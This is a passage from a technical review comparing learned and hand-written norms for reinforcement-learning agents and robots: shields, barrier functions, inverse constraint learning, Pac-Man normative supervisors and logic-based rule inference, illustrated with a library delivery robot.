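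But a robot kept out of the reading room may still fail to deliver the parcel. Suppose it learned its route before it had a shield. It heads for the reading room, and at the door the shield replaces "forward" with the robot's second choice, which may be a step back. The robot then tries to go forward again, and it could repeat this indefinitely, losing a point per step. If it trains with the shield in place, it can learn to take the corridor from the start and score 10.

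Suppose there is a second quiet room upstairs, where staff go to rest, and nobody put it on the list. The filter lets the robot drive through it. ICRL might have learned a rule for this room if the recordings showed people taking longer routes to avoid it. The designers could write "stay out of quiet rooms" instead, but the robot would then need a way to recognise a quiet room, which they might have to train on examples.

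A written filter tends to leave out norms that its writers forgot or never noticed, while ICRL often forbids places that demonstrators had no reason to visit, such as the courtyard, which the written rule leaves open. Which error is worse depends on whether the robot's owners care more about keeping the rest room undisturbed or getting parcels delivered.

### Two ways to spare the ghosts

Researchers have tested both learned and hand-written rules on "vegan" Pac-Man, who must not eat ghosts. The game is a useful test because eating ghosts earns points, so the norm conflicts with the task.

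Noothigattu and colleagues introduced this version in 2019 and had the agent learn the rule from demonstrations. At each moment, an "orchestrator" selects either a policy that reflects the demonstrated behaviour or one that plays for points. Neufeld and colleagues instead wrote the rule down and gave it to a supervisor, which corrects a trained agent only when its chosen move would break the rule.

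| | Learned rule | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Demonstrations of play that spares the ghosts | Norms in deontic logic |
| What the agent learns | Norm-following and point-scoring | Point-scoring |
| When the rule takes effect | When the orchestrator follows the norm-following policy | When the chosen move would break a norm |
| To protect only the blue ghost | New demonstrations | A changed rule |

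The Pac-Man results do not support a strict ranking of the two approaches, because the approaches differ in more than the source of the rule. The agents learned to play by different methods, and a better player reaches more power pellets and so gets more chances to eat a ghost. The orchestrator also balances the norm against the score, while the supervisor puts compliance first.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* makes a more controlled comparison, but both of the supervisors it compares use hand-written norms. One is Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor, and the other expresses the norms in a different logic. The player trained on 250 games, and the researchers tested the supervisor on 1,000 games with the same starting position. They also tested a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, who must spare only the blue ghost. These tests can show whether the choice of logic matters, but not whether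 writing a rule works better than learning it.

The results in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* are not comparable with any of these, because they come from a smaller maze with a single ghost. The paper used this maze because its learning method could not handle the full game.

Vegan Pac-Man also favours the written approach, since anyone can state its rule in a sentence. Researchers would have more reason to learn a norm from behaviour if people followed it but couldn't put it into words. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers could add a learned rule and a written rule separately to the same trained player.

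### What it costs to infer the rule

Yang and Sibai come closer to such a test, although their rules concern obstacles and physical limits. They use ICRL to infer a constraint and then train a neural barrier function on it. They give the rule against tailgating as an example of one that is hard to write down. Qadri and colleagues' result is an advantage here, because a barrier function has to exclude exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable.

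The algorithm starts with a controller that performs the task but ignores safety, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the controller from random starting points, and use the current constraint to label each state as safe or unsafe.
2. Train the barrier function on these labels.
3. Run the controller again with the barrier function as a filter.
4. Update the constraint to separate the resulting states from the expert's, and return to step 1.

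To save time, they usually trained the barrier function only in the last round and used a cruder filter until then. For comparison, they trained a second barrier function on states with the correct labels. This second version shows how well the filter could work if the designers had known the rule and stated it perfectly. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or other failure, then the percentage that reached the goal:

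| Task | Inferred constraint | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, circular obstacle | 0; 80.6 | 0; 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum, limits on its movement | 0.2; 99.8 | 0.6; 99.4 |
| Car, square obstacle | 1.8; 97.6 | 0.3; 99.6 |
| Quadrotor, avoid the ground | 17.1; 77.2 | 1.5; 98.0 |

Yang and Sibai describe the overall performance as comparable, which is fair for the pendulum and the car, but the quadrotor crashed about eleven times as often with the inferred constraint as with correct labels. Training the barrier function in every round reduced its crash rate to 9.3%, still six times the rate with correct labels. Two earlier methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations had crash rates of 66% and 75% on this task.

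The experiment made the rule easier to infer because the demonstrations came from the algorithm's own starting controller with a correct filter added. Every difference between the demonstrations and the unfiltered controller's behaviour was therefore due to the rule, whereas people also take detours for other reasons. Even so, the algorithm marked the area far from the circular obstacle as forbidden because no demonstrator had gone there.

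The method also needs a threshold for how suspicious a state must be before it counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used values from 0.3 to 0.6 for different tasks and found that a poor choice could badly damage performance. They suggest trying several values and keeping the best. But designers who compare the values by counting violations must be able to recognise a violation, which requires knowing the rule.

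The comparison also favors written rules because the correct labels are complete. In a real building, the written list might leave out the rest room upstairs. The experiment therefore measures how much worse an agent does when it infers a rule than when it knows the rule exactly, but in practice the choice is often between an inferred rule and an incomplete one.

### Written limits on a learned reward

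Designers can also write the norm by hand and have the agent learn the task, which is the reverse of ICRL. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) does this for a self-driving car. Its algorithm, Deep Constrained Inverse Q-learning, learns a driving reward from demonstrations and adds traffic rules that the demonstrators did not necessarily follow.

The learning part assumes that the expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's long-term value. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between their log probabilities. If the expert changes lanes three times as often as it stays in its lane in a given situation, the value of changing lanes is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The algorithm then subtracts the value of whatever follows each action to get the immediate reward.

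This avoids the repeated planning that makes maximum-entropy IRL slow. On a standard gridworld test, a simpler version of the algorithm that learned from samples took 21 minutes, while maximum-entropy IRL took about 8 hours. The simpler version's policy was also closer to the best one.

To add written rules, the algorithm estimates a second set of values that look ahead only to permitted actions:

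> Q_C(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (the highest Q_C among the permitted actions in the next state)

The agent then takes the permitted action with the highest Q_C. This prevents the robot from shuttling back and forth at the reading-room door. A filter added afterwards leaves the robot's plans unchanged, so it keeps heading for a door it cannot enter. With Q_C, the value of approaching the door already reflects that the robot will have to turn back.

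In the driving test, the demonstrations came from an agent trained on a simulated motorway without a keep-right rule. Kalweit and colleagues then added the German rule that drivers should move to the right when there is a gap of at least 20 seconds there. Across 260 traffic scenarios and five training runs, the new agent never broke the rule and drove only slightly slower than the expert. It also performed well with 1,000 samples, or about half an hour of driving.

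The lack of violations follows almost directly from the design, since the agent chooses only among permitted actions. The small loss of speed is more informative. An agent with the same written rule and the true reward did much worse after the same amount of training, so the learned reward seems to have made learning easier.

Drivers expect one another to keep right, and German law requires it, so this test comes closer than most to testing a social norm. No method could have inferred the rule from these demonstrations, because the expert did not follow it. Writing rules by hand is therefore useful when an agent moves somewhere with different norms and nobody has yet recorded how people there behave. However, the algorithm only had to decide when to change lanes, because separate controllers handled the car's speed and collision avoidance.

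### Learning a rule from another robot's filter

A robot can try to work out what another robot's safety filter is protecting. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, study teams in which one robot knows about an obstacle and its partner does not, for example while moving furniture together. The partner observes the first robot's state, the action it intended and the action its filter allowed. If the two actions differ, the filter must have intervened.

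The direction of the correction shows where the obstacle is, because the filter pushes the robot away from it. The size of the step shows how far away it is. Suppose the filter uses

> h = (distance to the obstacle's centre)² − (safety radius)²

and lets h fall by no more than half in each step. The safety radius is 1 metre, and the robot is 4 metres from the centre, so h = 15. It intends to move 2 metres closer, but the filter requires h to be at least 7.5 after the step. The robot therefore stops about 2.92 metres from the centre, having moved 1.08 metres.

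The partner does not know any of these distances, but it sees the 1.08-metre step and knows the filter's formula. Only one obstacle position, about 2.92 metres ahead of the first robot, fits both the length and direction of the step. The partner can therefore locate a round obstacle from a single correction.

The calculation is harder if the first robot may also have swerved to keep its grip on the furniture, because the equations then have one unknown too many. Nguyen and colleagues solve them numerically, starting from the answer they would get if the obstacle were the only reason for the swerve and staying close to that answer. The robots also take turns acting on their private knowledge while the others watch. The acting robot keeps a wider distance from the obstacle so that its partners stay clear of it even before they have located it.

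Over 100 simulated runs with two robots and two or three obstacles, the method found 90% of the obstacles and never inferred one that did not exist. Collisions averaged 0.1 per run. A comparison method, which tried obstacle positions until the filter's output matched, found 80% but also inferred an average of 7.4 non-existent obstacles per run. When the demonstrating robot used a simple distance limit without the gradual slowing of a barrier function, the method found only 19%, mainly because the demonstrator reacted after its partner had collided. The method also worked on two four-legged robots tied together with a rope.

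ICRL needs many demonstrations partly because it must infer what people would have done without the rule. Here the partner is told the intended action and the form of the filter, which removes most of that uncertainty. Nobody can observe the route a person would have preferred, so the method does not carry over directly to learning from people. Methods of this kind also need known, smooth dynamics, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The method could still help fill gaps in a written list. If the designers of one delivery robot had listed the upstairs rest room as off limits, a second robot that could read the first one's intended and corrected movements might learn to avoid it too.

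## Norms with exceptions, conflicts and an order in time

In an earlier example, a delivery robot with a fixed penalty began cutting through the reading room once its owners gave more weight to delay. That was a failure when the robot carried a parcel, but it may be right when the robot carries a defibrillator, because reaching someone whose heart has stopped matters more than not disturbing a few readers. The route is the same on both trips, so a fixed set of forbidden positions has to allow both or forbid both.

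A large penalty can sometimes separate the two cases. The shortcut saves 4 steps. If the robot loses 3 points for each step of delay with a parcel and 100 with a defibrillator, the shortcut saves 12 points in the first case and 400 in the second. With a penalty of 50, the robot would take the shortcut only when carrying the defibrillator. But it responds just to the size of the saving, so a long enough detour would still send it through the room with a parcel.

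A norm that gives way to a stronger consideration in some situations is *defeasible*. One way to represent it is as a rule with an exception, such as "stay out of the reading room unless you are carrying a defibrillator". To learn this rule from behaviour, the robot needs recordings that show what each person was carrying. Without that information, someone running through the room with a defibrillator looks like an ordinary rule-breaker, and Scobee and Sastry's search would reject the rule altogether.

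Norms can also conflict with one another or require actions in a certain order, and a list of forbidden positions represents neither the conflict nor the order. Most methods built for these problems express norms in logic.

### Rules instead of forbidden squares

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, turn individual forbidden actions into general rules. Their method repeats four steps:

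1. Use Scobee and Sastry's greedy search to pick one action that no demonstrator took, and mark it as forbidden in that state.
2. Search for short logical rules that exclude the forbidden actions and allow every demonstrated one. This kind of search is called inductive logic programming.
3. Work out everything else that the rules exclude, and forbid that too.
4. Return to step 1, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

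Step 3 saves time because a single forbidden move can lead to a rule that covers hundreds of others. The method also doesn't need a known task reward. Instead, it assumes that people want to reach the place where their recordings end. This is reasonable for drivers, but it would miss a goal partway through a recording, such as a stop at the coffee machine in the corridor.

The researchers tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The method learned one rule, that a larger disk may not sit on a smaller one. The researchers also tested it on simulated road junctions, using demonstrations from the simulator's own driving programs. There it learned rules including stopping at a red light and standing still when a car approaches from the right. These are real traffic rules, so this test is closer to social norms than a robot's invisible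 wall is, although no people took part.

They then trained new agents that could take only the actions the rules allowed, and compared them with agents that had no rules and agents that had only the forbidden actions from step 1. The table gives the measured probability that an agent broke at least one rule:

| Agent | Traffic lights: training | Traffic lights: afterwards | Priority to the right: training | Priority to the right: afterwards |
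|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned constraints | 32% | 3.6% | 13% | 0.43% |
| Forbidden actions only | 25% | 1.1% | 9% | 0.36% |
| Logical rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three kinds of agent also lost points for breaking a true rule, so the agents without constraints could learn to comply, but only by breaking the rules first. The last two rows differ because of generalisation. Both kinds of agent had the same number of inference rounds, but without logic each round forbids little more than one action in one state.

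The rules also helped at a new junction with both traffic lights and priority to the right. Agents with the rules from both old junctions never broke a rule there. Agents with the rules from only one old junction broke rules in at most 2% of cases during training, compared with 22% for agents that started with no rules. Someone first had to redefine terms such as "on the road" for the new map.

When demonstrations are scarce, rules can generalize a mistake as readily as a correct inference. If the light happened to be green in every recording, the method could conclude that a car must never be in front of a red light. A person reading that rule would probably spot the error at once, but would find a similar error much harder to spot in a neural network's cost function.

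### The pothole

These rules are hard constraints, so an agent that has learned to stay on the road can't leave it for any reason. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) uses a similar loop but enforces the rules with penalties. Its agent learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-term value of each action. Whenever the agent prefers an action that no expert took, a rule-learning system called ACUITY generalises from that action to a rule, which becomes a penalty in the agent's reward. Newer rules get larger penalties.

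In a traffic simulation, Symplex learned two rules that read roughly as follows:

- A move is invalid if it takes the car off the road.
- A move is invalid if it takes the car into a junction while the light is red.

Deane and Ray then gave Symplex further demonstrations from a larger map with a pothole in the road. A car with a hard rule against leaving the road would be stuck if it also had to avoid the pothole. Symplex added a rule against driving into the pothole, with a larger penalty than for leaving the road, so the car left the road, passed the pothole and returned.

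The published three-page extended abstract describes a case study. It reports no violation rates and no quantitative comparison with another method, so it shows that the idea can work in one example but not how often it would work or whether it beats ICRL.

The example also leaves some doubt about what Symplex learned. The rule "stay on the road" has not changed, and the learned program contains no clause such as "unless there is a pothole". The exception exists only because one penalty is larger than another. A person who read the rules without the penalties would find two prohibitions and couldn't tell which one takes priority.

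It is also unclear why the newer rule should be the stronger one. In the pothole case, the car happened to learn the more important rule second. If it had learned about potholes first and about staying on the road later, the same scheme would give the larger penalty to leaving the road, and the car might drive into the hole.

A rule with a written exception would avoid both problems. Deane and Ray suggest that a person could get one by rejecting "stay on the road" when ACUITY first proposes it and pointing the system towards rules that mention potholes. In principle, Baert and colleagues' method could also find such a rule by starting again with all the demonstrations, if those showed drivers swerving. The blanket ban would then contradict an observed action, so the search would have to find a narrower rule. Symplex's penalties have the advantage of letting the agent adapt without starting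 again.

With graded penalties, the delivery robot would again carry a parcel through the reading room if the delivery were urgent enough. A rule with a written exception only for defibrillators would keep parcels out, however urgent.

### Weighing norms that conflict

Sometimes two norms conflict, neither is an exception to the other, and the agent has to break one of them. The normative supervisors described earlier use hand-written rules to pick the lesser violation. Kasenberg and Scheutz try to learn which violation is lesser by watching what people do when their norms conflict.

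One method expresses each norm in linear temporal logic and measures how badly a trajectory breaks it. The *violation cost* is the smallest number of time steps one would have to ignore for the norm to hold, with later steps counting for less. Each norm has a weight, and the agent minimises the weighted sum of the violation costs.

Suppose the shortcut takes 6 steps, 3 of them inside the reading room, the corridor takes 10, and there is no discounting. The norm against being in the reading room has weight w₁. The norm that the patient should have a defibrillator has weight w₂, and every step before the robot arrives breaks it. The weighted violations add up to 3w₁ + 6w₂ on the shortcut and 10w₂ in the corridor, so the shortcut is better if 3w₁ is less than 4w₂. If people carrying defibrillators run through the room, w₁ is less than about 1.33w₂. If people carrying parcels go round, the norm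 of delivering parcels quickly has a weight below 0.75w₁.

To learn the weights, the algorithm assumes that people usually choose actions with a low weighted violation cost:

> π_w(a|s) ∝ exp( −β Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ(s, a) )

Here Vᵢ(s, a) is the expected violation cost for norm i after taking action a in state s, and β again measures how consistently people choose well. The state also records each norm's progress through time, such as whether a shopper has paid. The algorithm then looks for the weights that bring this policy closest to the observed one:

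> minimise over w:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ D( π_obs(·|sₜ) ‖ π_w(·|sₜ) ) ]

D is the KL divergence, and π_obs gives equal probability to every action the demonstrator took at least once in a given state. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a 3-by-3 grid. The agent started in the bottom-left corner and had two norms, to be in the "good" cell at the top left and to stay out of the "bad" cell between them. Moves went wrong 20% of the time, so even a longer route had some risk of ending in the bad cell. The researchers also gave the algorithm two decoy norms that the demonstrator did not have. One was to avoid the good cell and the other was to stay in the bad one. Each test used ten episodes of ten steps:

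| Demonstrator's behaviour | True weights (good cell, avoid bad cell) | Recovered weights | Weights on the decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0, 0 |
| Goes through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002, 0 |
| Goes round by the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0, 0.019 |
| Gives up on the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066, 0 |

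In the first three cases the learner's policy matched the demonstrator's exactly, even though its weights were sometimes far from the demonstrator's. As in the defibrillator example, a choice between routes only narrows the weights to a range. The demonstrator goes straight through the bad cell whenever avoiding it matters less than about 1.82 times as much as reaching the good one, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produce the same route as 0.668 and 0.332. They could produce different routes in a new conflict where the threshold is different.

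In the last case, the agent had merely given up on reaching the good cell, but the learner inferred a norm against entering it. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of β caused the error. ICRL makes a similar mistake in the courtyard example, where it infers that a place is off limits because nobody visits it.

The demonstrations came from the researchers' own planner, which follows exactly the model the learner assumes. People may judge violations differently from that model. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that duration is probably not what makes breaking a real moral norm bad. Opening someone's post, for example, is a violation that takes only a moment.

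Computation is a more immediate obstacle, because at each step the agent considers ignoring every possible combination of norms, and each added norm doubles the work. Scheutz and Little use a supermarket simulation that monitors 12 norms, which would mean 4,096 combinations per step. They describe these earlier weight-learning methods as feasible only in small domains.

### Penalties on features

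Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues ask a similar question in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, whether a driver should break the speed limit in an emergency. Their method, MESC-IRL, learns a penalty for each feature of a step, such as the square the agent is on, the square's colour or the direction the agent moves in. The agent then maximises the task reward minus the penalties, so the method is a form of reward correction.

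The method chooses the penalties that make the demonstrations most likely, by the same procedure as maximum-entropy IRL. To compare penalties between environments with different reward scales, Glazier and colleagues convert each one into a probability that the feature is constrained:

> ζ = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(penalty − σ) / σ ) )

Here σ measures how much rewards vary in the original and learned versions of the task. A penalty equal to σ gives a probability of 0.5, and a penalty of 3σ gives 0.88. A penalty of zero still gives 0.27, so the number is better used to compare features than as a literal probability.

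The tests used a 9-by-9 grid with 92 features, one for each of the 81 squares, 8 directions and 3 colour categories. On Scobee and Sastry's own grid, with hard constraints and predictable moves, Glazier and colleagues treated anything with a probability of at least 0.6 as forbidden. Their method did better than Scobee and Sastry's with few demonstrations and about as well with more.

They also tried random grids, both with predictable moves and with a 10% chance that an action would fail. They counted an error when the learned probability was too high or too low by more than a set margin. They report that both kinds of error fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew to 100. In their charts, false alarms did fall from around a tenth to almost none at the widest margin, but the rate of missed or underestimated constraints fell only from just under 10% to about 8%.

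These experiments reveal little about trade-offs, because breaking any rule carried the same penalty of 50. A straight move reduced the reward by 4 and reaching the goal added 10, so a detour of up to 12 straight moves lost less reward than a single violation. The demonstrators would rarely have had a reason to break a rule. Since all the rules were equally strong, the results also can't show whether the method distinguishes a weak norm from a strong one.

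The emergency example also needs more than separate penalties. Suppose the features are "in the reading room" and "carrying a defibrillator". MESC-IRL adds up the penalties, so the robot gets the same penalty for entering the room whatever it is carrying. To learn the exception, MESC-IRL would need a combined feature such as "in the reading room without a defibrillator", which the designers would have to think of in advance. Otherwise the designers have to represent the emergency in the task reward, and the robot again weighs that reward against the penalty.

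Both methods learn their trade-offs from behaviour, while MORAL learns them from a person's choices between examples. Behaviour is easier to collect but informative only if the recordings contain conflicts. Emergencies are rare, so weeks of footage from the reading room might not contain one.

### Rules about order

Suppose the library lets people into the reading room once they have signed in at the desk. The recordings then show many people inside the room, all of whom signed in first. A cost function that depends only on position would treat the room as open, and the robot would drive in without signing in. The rule about paying before leaving a shop raised the same problem.

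*ILCL* learns such rules as formulas in temporal logic. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, for example "the distance to the desk is less than 1 metre". It alternates between searching for a formula and training a policy:

1. Start with a population of simple formulas, such as "always A" or "A until B", together with some random longer ones.
2. Score each formula by the share of the learner's past trajectories that break it. The score is zero if even one demonstration breaks it, and longer formulas lose points.
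3. Keep the best formulas, swap parts between them and make random changes, for four or five rounds.
4. Train a policy to earn as much task reward as it can while obeying the best formula. Add its trajectories to the pool and return to step 1.

Whether an episode satisfies a formula may be clear only at the end, which gives the agent little to learn from. The method therefore spreads the cost of a violation evenly over every step of the episode. The agent's state also records its progress through the formula, for example whether it has already visited the desk. After the last round, the researchers keep the formula whose policy behaves most like the demonstrators.

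They tested the method on three simulated tasks with four rules between them. The table gives an example of a learned formula's performance under each rule. The researchers ran 1,000 trips that obeyed the learned formula and checked how many broke the true one:

| Task | True rule | Trips breaking the true rule | Reward (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always avoid red regions, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% | 0.83 |
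| Navigation | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping a floor with a roller | Press firmly between two points and do not touch the floor before them | 0% | 0.97 |
| Inserting a peg into a shallow hole | Keep the peg against the hole once tilted, and against the gripper until it is in | 11.2% | 0.95 |

None of these is a social norm, though "red, then green, then blue" has the same form as "take a basket, pay, then leave".

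The baselines were the ICRL method of Anwar and colleagues, Jang and colleagues' transferable constraint learning, Kim and colleagues' multi-task method, and two hierarchical methods that learn to divide a task into stages, Option-GAIL (an extension of GAIL) and Hier-AIRL (an extension of AIRL). In the training environments, *ILCL* had the lowest violation rate on every task. Its rate on the first navigation rule was high, at 32.5%, but 50.4% lower than that of Hier-AIRL, the best baseline there.

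The methods were then tested in changed environments, with a navigation area 1.5 times larger, a wavy floor, and holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees instead of at most 10. *ILCL* again had the lowest violation rates. Every baseline broke the rule in more than 85.9% of episodes, except Hier-AIRL on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start and earned little reward. The two hierarchical methods did badly even though only they received extra features related to the task reward.

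On the peg task in the new environments, *ILCL* broke the rule in 63.3% of episodes. Most of these violations were tiny, but a single bad step makes the whole episode count as a violation. Training also contributed, because the Lagrange multiplier lets the agent accept some violations in exchange for reward. When the agent obeyed the example formula for this task, violations occurred on only 11.2% of trips, so *ILCL* seems to have learned the rule better than it enforced it.

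The ICRL baselines had little chance of winning, because their state doesn't record whether the agent has already reached the green region. The result therefore doesn't show that logic works better than a neural network. A stronger test would give the ICRL methods the same memory as *ILCL* and let them learn an ordinary cost function using it.

Scheutz and Little learn an order in a simpler way. They look for places that every demonstrator visited and check what changed between one and the next. If every shopper arrives at the baskets without one and leaves with one, the learner infers an obligation to have a basket at some point. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. It can also keep these obligations in order.

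This needs far less computation than *ILCL*, but it treats every shared step as an obligation. Leaving a shop without buying anything is acceptable, yet the learned norms require a non-empty basket. If both shoppers had milk on their lists, the learner could infer that buying milk is obligatory. More varied shopping trips would remove some of these errors, but not those that arise because every demonstrator wants to buy something.

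### What people have to supply

Readable rules let someone check what an agent has learned before it meets the public, and every method here offers some way to correct a mistake. In return, people have to provide the terms in which the rules are written:

| Method | What a person can read | How to correct it | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical constraint inference | A list of prohibitions | Edit or delete a rule | Terms such as "on the road", background facts and the permitted forms of rule |
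| Symplex | Prohibitions, but not which one gives way | Reject a proposed rule or add an example during training | The task reward and terms such as "before the pothole" |
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | A weight for each norm | Change a weight | Every candidate norm, written in logic, and a model of the environment |
| MESC-IRL | A penalty and a probability for each feature | Change or remove a penalty | The features, the task reward and a model of the environment |
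| *ILCL* | A formula with numerical thresholds | Edit the formula and retrain the policy | The task reward and measurements such as distance to each region |
| Scheutz and Little | Obligations, in order | Delete an obligation | Statements that are true or false in each state, such as "has a basket" |

A learned rule can be hard to read. For the task of visiting red, green and blue in turn, *ILCL* produced a formula that translates to "eventually blue, until green, until red". It takes some thought to see that this puts red first, and more to see where it differs from the true rule. Someone without training in logic would probably understand the rule better by watching the robot.

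Methods that produce readable rules also tend to handle only smaller problems. In a separate workshop paper, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) observe that constraint-inference methods either produce rules or lists that people can inspect, or use neural networks to scale to complex problems but become harder to interpret. In the traffic junctions, for example, finding the rules took so long that it cancelled out the time saved in training the agent.

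The need for predefined terms also makes learning less useful. Symplex can learn a rule about potholes only if somebody has defined "before the pothole", and a designer who thinks of that probably already knows that cars should swerve. Similarly, a designer who supplies the term "carrying a defibrillator" for the reading room could write the exception by hand. Learning is more useful if the terms are general. With a term for each kind of object that people carry, a learner could discover from recordings that people also run through the room with fire extinguishers or insulin, which the designer may not have considered.
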